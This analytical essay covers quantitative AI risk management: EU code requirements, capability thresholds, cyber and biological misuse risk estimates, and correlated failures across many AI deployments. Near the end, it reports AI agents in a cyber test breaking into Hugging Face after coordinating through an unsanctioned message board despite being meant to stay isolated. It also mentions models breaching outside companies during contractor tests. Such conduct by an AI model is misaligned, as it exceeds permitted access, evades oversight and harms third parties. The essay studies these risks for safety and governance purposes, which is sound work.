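Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* may express their risk estimates as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable form. The estimates may be in words, such as a score of "moderate" or a matrix cell labeled "unlikely, high impact". A company could therefore comply by using the kind of grid that put the factory fire and the pandemic in the same cell, or a full distribution that showed how much they differed.

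OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for the EU code and California's law, shows that the requirement may change little. OpenAI states that it estimates severity and probability for cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the public version contains no such figures. OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable" using three tiers, which again describe what a model can do. The top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold. For harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, OpenAI has not yet settled on tiers and considers monitoring after release more useful.

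The code requires tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. A company that sets only a few tiers can run out of them. Astra reached the Critical cyber level less than four months after OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework on 28 May, and the framework's public version has no fourth cyber tier. Unless the full version has one, OpenAI would need to add a tier or use some other criterion.

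The code's safety margins are also hard to apply to abilities. If a boiler must stay below 10 bar and its gauge may be off by 1 bar, an engineer can set the alarm at 9. Nobody can say how far below "novice can create a known threat" a model should stay, because the description has no units. OpenAI's example of a margin is to assume the higher class when in doubt. This is a sensible precaution against poor tests, but it does not measure how much room remains before the harm becomes unacceptable.

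### Deriving the threshold from a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company, or preferably a regulator, decide how much risk is acceptable before setting capability thresholds. The limit might be, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of a cyber attack costing a given amount by more than a given number of percentage points. Analysts would then trace the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit, and work out which safeguards would bring the risk back within it. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to determine which safety measures are adequate.

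Suppose a regulator borrows HSE's figure and decides that one AI model may add at most 1 in 5,000 a year to the frequency of attacks that kill 50 or more people. Suppose also that analysts estimate that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. If every group has access to the model and it triples their chances, it adds 2 in 100,000 for each group, or 1 in 5,000 altogether. The threshold is therefore the ability to triple a group's chance of success. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from using the model, the threshold rises to multiplying the remaining group's chance by 21.

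A threshold derived this way rests on reasoning that critics can dispute step by step. The calculation also includes the number of attackers, the reach of the model and the strength of the safeguards, which a list of abilities leaves out. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on risk would let companies replace safeguards that prove unsuitable, as long as the risk stays within the limit.

The weakness of this approach is that its inputs are uncertain. If a hundred groups make an attempt each year instead of ten, the model can raise their chances of success by only a fifth before it exceeds the same limit. With so little history to go on, the estimated number of attempts could easily be off by a factor of ten, which would move the threshold from a large improvement to one that tests could barely detect. A company that wants to release its model also has a motive to choose the lower estimate.

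Koessler and colleagues accept these objections and acknowledge that weighing harms against the benefits of a general-purpose technology involves difficult value judgements. They recommend that companies use limits on risk to inform capability thresholds, but not to determine them, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. The limits could play a more direct part if estimates improve. Their recommendation seems right for now, but even a poor estimate is useful if the company publishes it, because outsiders can then see whether the company assumed ten attackers or a hundred when it set a threshold.

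### How complete the frameworks are

Few companies have taken the first step of stating a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

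| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if one company adopted every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company could score three times the median by copying the best competitor on each one. It would gain least in analysing and evaluating risks, the part that includes limits on probability and severity, because no company does this well. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could check.

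Many companies also scored poorly on internal oversight. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so readers cannot tell later whether the company broke a commitment. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown dangers, which a scheme built from a fixed list of capabilities is likely to miss.

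The scores measure what companies have written down, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They took their standard from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The finding about risk limits is more reliable, because readers can look for such a limit in the frameworks. The assessment also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% does not describe the current text.

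### Marginal risk

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. This is a form of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of the models and tools people already have. This approach is appealing because, if criminals can download an equally capable model for free, withholding another one protects almost nobody and denies honest users the benefits.

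OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition still allows large reductions in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests and a competitor's stop 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still be more careful than the competitor. If the competitor then dropped to 50%, OpenAI could drop to 55%. The less careful company would in effect set the standard for both. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each reduction will seem to add little risk once the competitor's model is available.

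Judging each model only by how much it adds to the existing risk can hide a large increase in the total. Suppose the chance of a very large cyber incident is 1% a year, and companies release any model that raises the existing chance by no more than a tenth. If every model raises it by the full tenth, the first release adds only 0.1 percentage points, but after 20 releases the chance is 6.7% a year. Every company can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. If they had compared the chance after each release with the original 1%, they would have noticed at the eighth release that it had more than doubled.

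A fixed starting point guards against this, and OpenAI already uses one in biology. Its High threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not move as it does in the jailbreak ratings. But a fixed baseline is a poor way to judge a single release, since a model can be far ahead of 2021 tools and add nothing to what is available today. A company would need to report both how much its own model adds to what is already available and the total increase since a fixed year.

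Someone would still have to enforce a limit on total risk. HSE's limit covers a whole site, whose operator can be made to comply. Competing AI companies have no common operator, and none of them can keep the total within a limit while the others continue to release models. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk. Regulators may also be the only ones able to enforce a limit that several companies share.

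## Estimating AI-enabled cyber and biological harm

A regulator can enforce a limit on total risk only if somebody can estimate that risk. Researchers have tried to estimate the risk from AI-assisted cyber attacks, where past crimes provide some data. For biological weapons, they have described how to make an estimate but have not produced one, because there are almost no past attacks to learn from.

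SaferAI, which scored AI companies' safety frameworks, argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that these companies already estimate the chance of disaster without stating their estimates. A company that considers its safeguards good enough must believe that the remaining chance is acceptably low. A critic may think the chance is higher than the company believes, or may accept an estimate of, say, 5% and consider that far too high.

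### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines risk modelling as laying out detailed routes to harm and then estimating the likelihood and severity of the steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for cyber crime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the method in general form. It has six steps:

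1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is broken down further into the stages of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it.
3. Estimate a baseline for every factor in a world where AI gives attackers no real help.
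4. Choose indicators of AI capability. Murray and colleagues used two sets of 40 tasks: Cybench, which consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of yearly losses.

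In an invented scenario, 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 8% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, the attempts per gang to 60 and the success rate to 10%, the expected loss rises to $360 million. Each of the three factors grows by only 20% to 25%, but the loss grows by 80%, so looking at one ability at a time can be misleading.

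In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's answers together. Mixing experts within a run would cause high and low answers to partly cancel, making the spread of results look too narrow.

Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, so the scenarios chosen by Murray and colleagues are useful in themselves. But Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so their results cannot be used to estimate what share of all cyber crime AI makes worse.

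### Nine kinds of cyber attack

The actors in the nine scenarios range from amateurs (level 1) to the most capable state agencies (level 5). Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of the best AI available in October 2025, compared with the baseline.

| Scenario | Attacker's level | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraudulent business emails | 1 | Largest increase |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Increase |
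| Breaking in and selling the access | 2 | Increase |
| Flooding websites with traffic | 3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Decrease |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Increase |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Increase |
| Espionage | 5 | Decrease |

Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. No single factor explained the increases in estimated harm, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. Estimated harm was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task.

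These estimates become outdated quickly. In October 2025 the best model solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading models solved about 93% of it. BountyBench was still hard for these models, so attackers now have AI that falls somewhere between the two levels that Murray and colleagues examined.

Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others, and revise them. This process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate estimates in the roles of five invented experts. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

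In the ransomware scenario, where the two can be compared, Claude's estimates of the chance of success at each stage were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. However, the human estimates are not a reliable standard for comparison. One person gave a value with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer however difficult the benchmark task was.

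The uncertainty is very lopsided. In the human experts' results, the average increase was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results because a few very bad outcomes pulled it up. Planning for the typical result would therefore mean preparing for much less harm than planning for the average. The tail of very bad outcomes also grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable.

The two decreases in the table are probably weak evidence about crime. Claude reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that Claude also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which alone lowers an average. Their formula for quantities adds the lowest value, the highest value and four times the most likely value, and divides by six. If damage per attack is most likely $5 million but could be anywhere from $1 million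 to $100 million, the average is about $20 million. If Claude raises the most likely value to $6 million but narrows the range to $3–12 million, the average falls by about two-thirds, to $6.5 million.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they offer for other experts to dispute. A forecast of 20% more attempts is easier to prove wrong than a forecast that AI will "significantly" help attackers. SaferAI points out that the nuclear industry's early risk estimates were also poor and improved under outside criticism. That comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because engineers can observe how often pumps and valves fail, whereas Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data linking benchmark scores to the number of ransomware gangs.

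### From global cybercrime to one AI model

Anterola and colleagues used a similar structure to estimate how much harm a single model would add. They divided cyber crime into ten pathways, or types of attack, and calculated each one as follows:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The AI share is the expected harm with AI minus the baseline. This share is then multiplied by an exposure figure, which is 1 if the public can use the model over the internet and higher or lower for other kinds of release.

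The baseline is Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's early 2026 estimate that cyber crime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and worldwide spending on security. Their total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

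Estimates vary widely depending on what is counted. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints with reported losses of $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate of $500 billion. The FBI figure is a lower bound, since many victims never complain. An article that Murray and colleagues cite suggests $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion for 2025. The $500 billion also includes spending on defence, so a country that bought better protection and suffered fewer attacks could appear to suffer the same harm. Some criminals were already using AI by 2026, so the $500 billion may not be a true baseline for harm without AI.

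In their main calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, Anterola and colleagues assumed that anyone could use the model. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assumed that the model would increase attempts by 20% and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. These are the totals for the ten pathways, grouped by type of attack.

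| Type of attack | Baseline per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
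| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Most of these inputs are the researchers' own starting assumptions, as they openly state. They also chose the baseline values so that the ten pathways add up to $500 billion. The table is therefore not evidence that mass phishing matters more than attacks on infrastructure.

The calculation also omits some harm that the definition seems to include. It counts the extra attempts that AI makes possible but keeps existing attackers' success rates unchanged. If the higher success rates applied to every attempt in the first three rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion. Neither figure is clearly right, because only some existing attackers will use the model.

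Defenders' use of AI would lower the total. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI doesn't help defenders, although companies already use it to filter phishing emails. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm in the first two rows, and to $18.25 billion if it cancelled all of it.

### How release changes the estimate

The capability thresholds put a model in the same class regardless of who can use it. Scaling the harm estimate by how the model is released addresses this gap. The ranges below reflect only the uncertainty in the $500 billion figure.

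| Who can use the model | Exposure | Added harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and alter it | 2 | $136 billion | $27–272 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet | 1 | $68 billion | $14–136 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $39 billion | $8–79 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.3 billion | $0.06–0.6 billion |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

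When access is limited to vetted customers, the exposure figure is lowest for amateurs, who would rarely pass the checks, and highest for state agencies, which could pose as legitimate firms.

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from the one California and New York use for a single incident. They regard the result for public access as firm because the whole range exceeds $1 billion. But $1 billion is 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any model that helped criminals at all would exceed it, and doing so is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

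The result for vetted customers is more useful but much less certain. To keep the added harm under $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The table puts vetted access well below that, but only because the researchers assumed exposure figures for which they cite no source. If vetting let through a little over three times as much misuse as they assumed, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. An auditor could check the assumed figures by measuring how often false identities pass vetting, how often users get around the filters, and how often criminals take over a customer's account.

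### A floor for cyber capability

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, or floor, at which every company would have to strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches this floor if it can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network with a fixed amount of computing. No model released before 2026 had done this, but GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They also propose higher floors for finding unknown flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended systems.

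One advantage of this test is that outsiders can repeat it. It would also have applied to both OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026, when only OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold.

To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of meeting the requirement in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Requiring the success rate to exceed some small figure would be easier to defend statistically, although people would argue about the figure.

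The floor also has little connection with the estimate of harm. The same calculation would still give $49.9 billion of added harm for a model that never completed the simulated attack, compared with $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues accept this and justify the floor by the change in capability alone. That is reasonable, but it makes the floor another capability threshold rather than one derived from a limit on harm.

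It is also unclear what success in the simulation means for real crime. The calculation uses the 60% success rate from the simulation for attacks on large firms. Anterola and colleagues took the chance of success at each stage from the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, and multiplying those chances gives only 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

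### Why there is no biological floor

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons and decided that there was too little evidence to set a floor. For cyber attacks, they could start from surveys, breach reports and simulated networks. Successful modern biological attacks of any sophistication are so rare that the baseline rate is effectively zero, and nobody has observed how often a group completes every stage. Experts can estimate the chance of success, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

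Anterola and colleagues describe an attack as six stages, from planning to release, and multiply the chances of completing each one. AI currently helps most with stages that depend on information, while other stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. They therefore argue that gains in planning do little to raise the overall chance of a successful attack.

A group's chance of carrying out an attack is the product of its chances of completing each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. If a group has a 40% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of completing everything else, its overall chance is 0.4%. AI that raises the planning figure to 80% raises the overall chance to 0.8%. Expected deaths also double, even though the difficult stages keep the overall chance below 1%.

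The difficult stages may also protect less than they seem to. If a group can try two independent routes through a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, its chance of completing the stage is 19%. Laboratory robots and AI design tools could turn some practical problems into information problems. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the physical barriers as real for now but likely to weaken.

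No test has been found that covers the whole sequence of steps leading to harm, still leaves room for higher scores, and has been checked by several organisations. In 2024, RAND, a research institute, compared attack plans written with and without AI and found no significant difference in their quality. Anthropic ran laboratory-planning trials in which participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anthropic's trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

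Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future floor. Experts would estimate how much AI improves each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would reach the floor if the 90th percentile of the simulated improvement exceeded a preset ratio, such as 2, and the improvement came mainly from the difficult stages. Using the 90th percentile is cautious because it gives weight to bad but plausible results. It also means that wide disagreement alone could trigger the floor, even if most of the experts expected no improvement.

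### The laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial reported in 2026, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biological tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

With groups of about equal size, these percentages correspond to four people and five. Because these numbers are so small, the rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates is wide, from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as AI letting half the novices succeed, but it does not rule out that AI doubled their chances.

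The trial also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to be public. Later models score higher on written tests of practical virology, with Anterola and colleagues reporting about 52% for a leading model in April 2026, compared with roughly 22% for human experts. Earlier models had also done well on written tests, so the trial gives reason to doubt that such scores translate directly into laboratory success, but it does not show that the gap between the two will last.

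It also does not cover trained scientists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack. A model that is nearly useless to a beginner who cannot keep cells alive could still save an experienced team months of work.

### Frequency when attackers adapt

Past crime rates are a poor guide to future ones, even without new technology. In two reports cited by Murray and colleagues, the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments reached a record of more than $1 billion in 2023, then fell by about 36% the following year. A forecast that assumed payments would stay at their 2023 level would have been far too high. Criminals also change their methods. One well-known ransomware group used to both steal and lock its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them.

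The records are also incomplete. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and victims report only the attacks they notice and are willing to admit. If 100 successful attacks become public and analysts do not know whether there were 1,000 attempts or 100,000, the success rate could be 10% or 0.1%. AI could raise a 10% success rate at most tenfold, but it could raise a 0.1% rate by a much larger factor.

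Defenders respond as well. If AI doubles the number of attempts from 10,000 to 20,000 but better filters cut the success rate from 5% to 2%, the number of successful attacks falls from 500 to 400. Murray and colleagues left such responses out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. This may be true in the first months after a new model appears, before defenders fix the flaws that attackers can find with it. The assumption is weaker over several years, and a hospital with old computers will respond more slowly than a bank.

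AI could also increase the number of attacks without increasing the number of criminals. If 500 gangs each make 40 attempts a year, they make 20,000 in total. One gang running 1,000 AI agents that each make an attempt a day would make 365,000 a year. Murray et al. and Anterola et al. start from historical attack volumes and adjust them upwards, so they could greatly underestimate the number of attacks that run without people.

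Adjusting past rates does not work for new kinds of attack. If amateurs have never sabotaged a power station, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. Analysts then have to guess an absolute number of attempts, which Murray and colleagues recognise as a different problem from estimating a change. Their method does not cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

For the rarest and worst attacks, the estimate may depend on very few people. If 1,000 unskilled groups each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a biological attack each year, and two skilled groups each have a 1 in 100 chance, the skilled groups account for 95% of the expected attacks. AI that doubles every unskilled group's chance adds 0.001 expected attacks a year, while AI that raises the skilled groups' chances by a tenth adds 0.002. A third skilled group would raise the original total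 by nearly half. Surveys and benchmarks can't determine how many skilled groups there are, and intelligence agencies that have some idea are unlikely to publish it.

### What the models treat as independent

Multiplying the success probabilities for each stage of an attack gives the correct probability for the whole attack only if each one is the chance of success for attackers who have completed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed 90% of the time at each of four stages, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 50% at every stage, and multiplying four of these gives about 6%. The true figure is about 33%, because 90% of the attackers who pass the first stage are skilled and likely to pass the rest.

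Murray and colleagues ask their experts for the conditional figures, which avoids this error if the experts answer the question as asked. Doing so is hard because some stages occur several times in one attack, and the expert has to combine those occurrences mentally. Anterola and colleagues define their cyber figures the same way but do not adjust them for the attackers' skill, and they acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages. Their biological model adjusts for skill but has no figures yet.

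When attackers have two routes to the same goal, both groups calculate the overall chance of success as if the routes were independent. If the same alert security team guards both, attackers who fail on one route are more likely to fail on the other, so the calculation overstates their chance of success.

The other factors raise a similar problem. In Murray and colleagues' model, the number of attackers and the damage per attack both depend on what AI can do, but not directly on each other. In practice, the most capable gangs may choose the richest victims. If 90 weak gangs each succeed once a year and take $100,000, and 10 strong gangs each succeed ten times a year and take $5 million each time, the yearly loss is $509 million. Multiplying the 190 successes by $590,000, the average across gangs of the amount taken per success, gives only $112 million.

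Anterola and colleagues add up their ten pathways as if they were separate. But criminals often use stolen passwords to start a ransomware attack, so one crime can be counted under two pathways. Murray and colleagues had the same problem with gangs that break into networks and sell the access, since most of the damage comes when the buyer uses it. They had to estimate that damage roughly, and they suggest linking the scenarios in future.

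Even when summed correctly, the expected yearly loss does not show whether attacks would happen on separate days or all at once through a shared flaw, because the total is the same in either case.

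## Correlated failures across many deployments

Suppose 10,000 firms each run a copy of the same AI system to approve payments. Each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly in a given year, and a failure costs the firm $100,000. The expected loss is $100 per firm per year, which most firms would reasonably accept. Across all the firms, the expected total is ten failures and $1 million in losses a year.

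If the copies fail independently, most years will have close to ten failures. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically are from the average, is 3.2, and a year with more than 25 failures would come less than once in 50,000 years. If instead one shared fault makes either every copy fail or none, the average is still ten failures a year, but the standard deviation is 316. In 999 years out of 1,000 no copy fails, and in the remaining year all 10,000 fail and cost $1 billion.

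No single firm's risk has changed, so each firm can still reasonably accept it. But a government or insurer that must deal with all the failures now faces a possible loss 1,000 times the yearly average. That loss is at the dollar threshold for a catastrophe in California and New York, if it counts as a single incident under their laws.

A good safety record is also weaker evidence when copies share a fault. Suppose all 10,000 copies run for five years without a failure. If they fail independently, this amounts to 50,000 years of experience, and the 3/n rule puts the yearly chance of failure below about 1 in 17,000. If they all fail together, it amounts to only five years, which is consistent with a yearly chance as high as 45%.

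### How a small correlation adds up

Most real cases fall between these two extremes. If N deployments each have a chance p of failing, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent failures, and the part inside them adds the effect of every pair that tends to fail together. With 10,000 deployments there are about 50 million pairs, so even a weak correlation has a large effect.

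| Correlation r | Average failures per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

With a correlation of 0.01 between failures, if one deployment has failed, the chance that another has also failed is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. In a trial with 100 deployments, this correlation only doubles the variance of the number of failures compared with independent failures, which would be very hard to notice when failures are so rare. With 10,000 deployments, it multiplies the variance by about 100.

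The standard deviation still doesn't show a planner how many copies could fail at once, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same figure. With r at 0.01, about 110 copies might fail in one year out of 11, with no failures in the other ten. Or about ten copies might fail in almost every year, but all 10,000 fail once in 100,000 years. Both patterns average ten failures a year with a standard deviation of about 32. A repair team could prepare for 110 failures but probably not for 10,000, so an assessor should also estimate how many deployments each shared fault could reach.

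### Two checks that fail together

Correlation also weakens backup systems. Nuclear engineers often estimate this effect with the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failures into those that happen separately and those that a shared cause inflicts on every similar component at once. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each of two components has a chance Q of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is:

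βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose an AI company has two filters for harmful requests, and each misses 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same request about once in a million. If a tenth of each filter's failures have a shared cause, both miss about once in 10,000, 100 times as often. Shared-cause failures, the βQ term, account for nearly all of these joint misses. A third filter of the same kind would therefore hardly help, although it would reduce joint misses to one in a billion if all three were independent.

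A shared cause of failure can change the risk tier of the depot's boiler. The army fitted a bursting disc as a backup to the relief valve, and the calculated risk fell from Serious to Medium. But if scale in the pipe the two devices share causes a tenth of each device's failures, the boiler bursts about once in 500,000 years rather than once in 50 million. Its chance of bursting during its 25-year life is then 1 in 20,000, which is in the Remote band, so the risk is still Serious.

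The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component. Nuclear engineers have more detailed versions for causes that disable only some components. They can also estimate beta from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators, while AI companies have little comparable data. To show by testing alone that fewer than one in a million harmful requests get past both of two filters, a company would need to run about 3 million harmful test requests without both filters missing the same one.

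Two checks can also fail together without any shared event, because some cases are hard for both. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this idea to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. Suppose half of all programming jobs are easy and half are hard. The writing model makes no mistakes on easy jobs and a serious one on 20% of hard jobs. The checking model would miss no mistakes on easy jobs and 20% of those on hard jobs. Each model has an average failure rate of 10%, so multiplying the averages suggests that a mistake gets through on 1% of jobs. In fact, a mistake gets through on 4% of hard jobs, or 2% of all jobs. In general, the error from multiplying the averages equals the covariance of the two failure rates, a measure of how much they rise and fall together.

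Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted independently. If it misses 20% of the writer's mistakes and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the company should double its estimate of how many mistakes get through. The company has to measure the ratio again whenever either model changes.

### Routes to correlation

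Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish failures of one widely used model from simultaneous failures of several models. They criticize the EU AI Act for tying systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, because a less advanced model in very wide use could also cause widespread disruption. The distinction matters for prevention because using a second company's model helps with some routes to correlated failure but does little for others.

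| Route | Example | Does a second company's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Every copy misreads a new invoice format | Usually |
| Similar training | Two models learn the same mistake from public code | Only partly |
| Shared tool or contractor | A faulty database gives several models the wrong prices | Rarely |
| Reused attack | A criminal tries one successful prompt on every target | Only if the prompt fails on it |
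| Influence between agents | One AI agent's error persuades others | Only partly |

Organisation charts are a poor guide to how failures become correlated. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, requires the people who verify a system to be technically, managerially and financially independent of those who build it. Two companies could meet all three requirements while using the same AI model, or different models trained on much of the same public data.

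In one real example of failures linked by a shared contractor, models from Meta and Google both breached outside companies during tests run by the same contractor. Two cases are too few to show how much of the fault was the contractor's and how much was the models'. But a customer who used one company's model as a backup for the other's could easily have overlooked the connection, because a list of models doesn't show which contractor tested them.

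Attackers can choose how many failures happen together. Someone who discovers a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can use it against one firm, or save it and attack thousands at once. The correlation between failures could therefore be close to zero for years and close to 1 on the day of an attack, so measurements from ordinary errors are a poor guide to attacks.

Even if agents start out failing separately, their failures can become correlated when they influence one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them, and cascades, in which one agent's error becomes another's input. Suppose that one failure a year starts independently among the 10,000 deployments, and each failure triggers an average of 0.9 others.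 The yearly average is again ten. If the number triggered varies randomly, the standard deviation is about 32, the same as with a correlation of 0.01. If each failure triggered more than one other on average, a single error could spread through much of the population.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through an unsanctioned message board. If each agent had independently had a 1 in 100 chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible.

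We can't tell from the total how much the messages contributed and how much the shared model and task did, since similar agents might have attacked without any contact. The total does show that testing agents one at a time may be a poor guide to what a large group of them will do. It is also evidence that a shared cause doesn't always affect every copy, because about 500 agents did not take part.

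### Evidence from separately written programs

Software engineers studied correlated failures long before AI could write programs. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. The method is most useful if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests.

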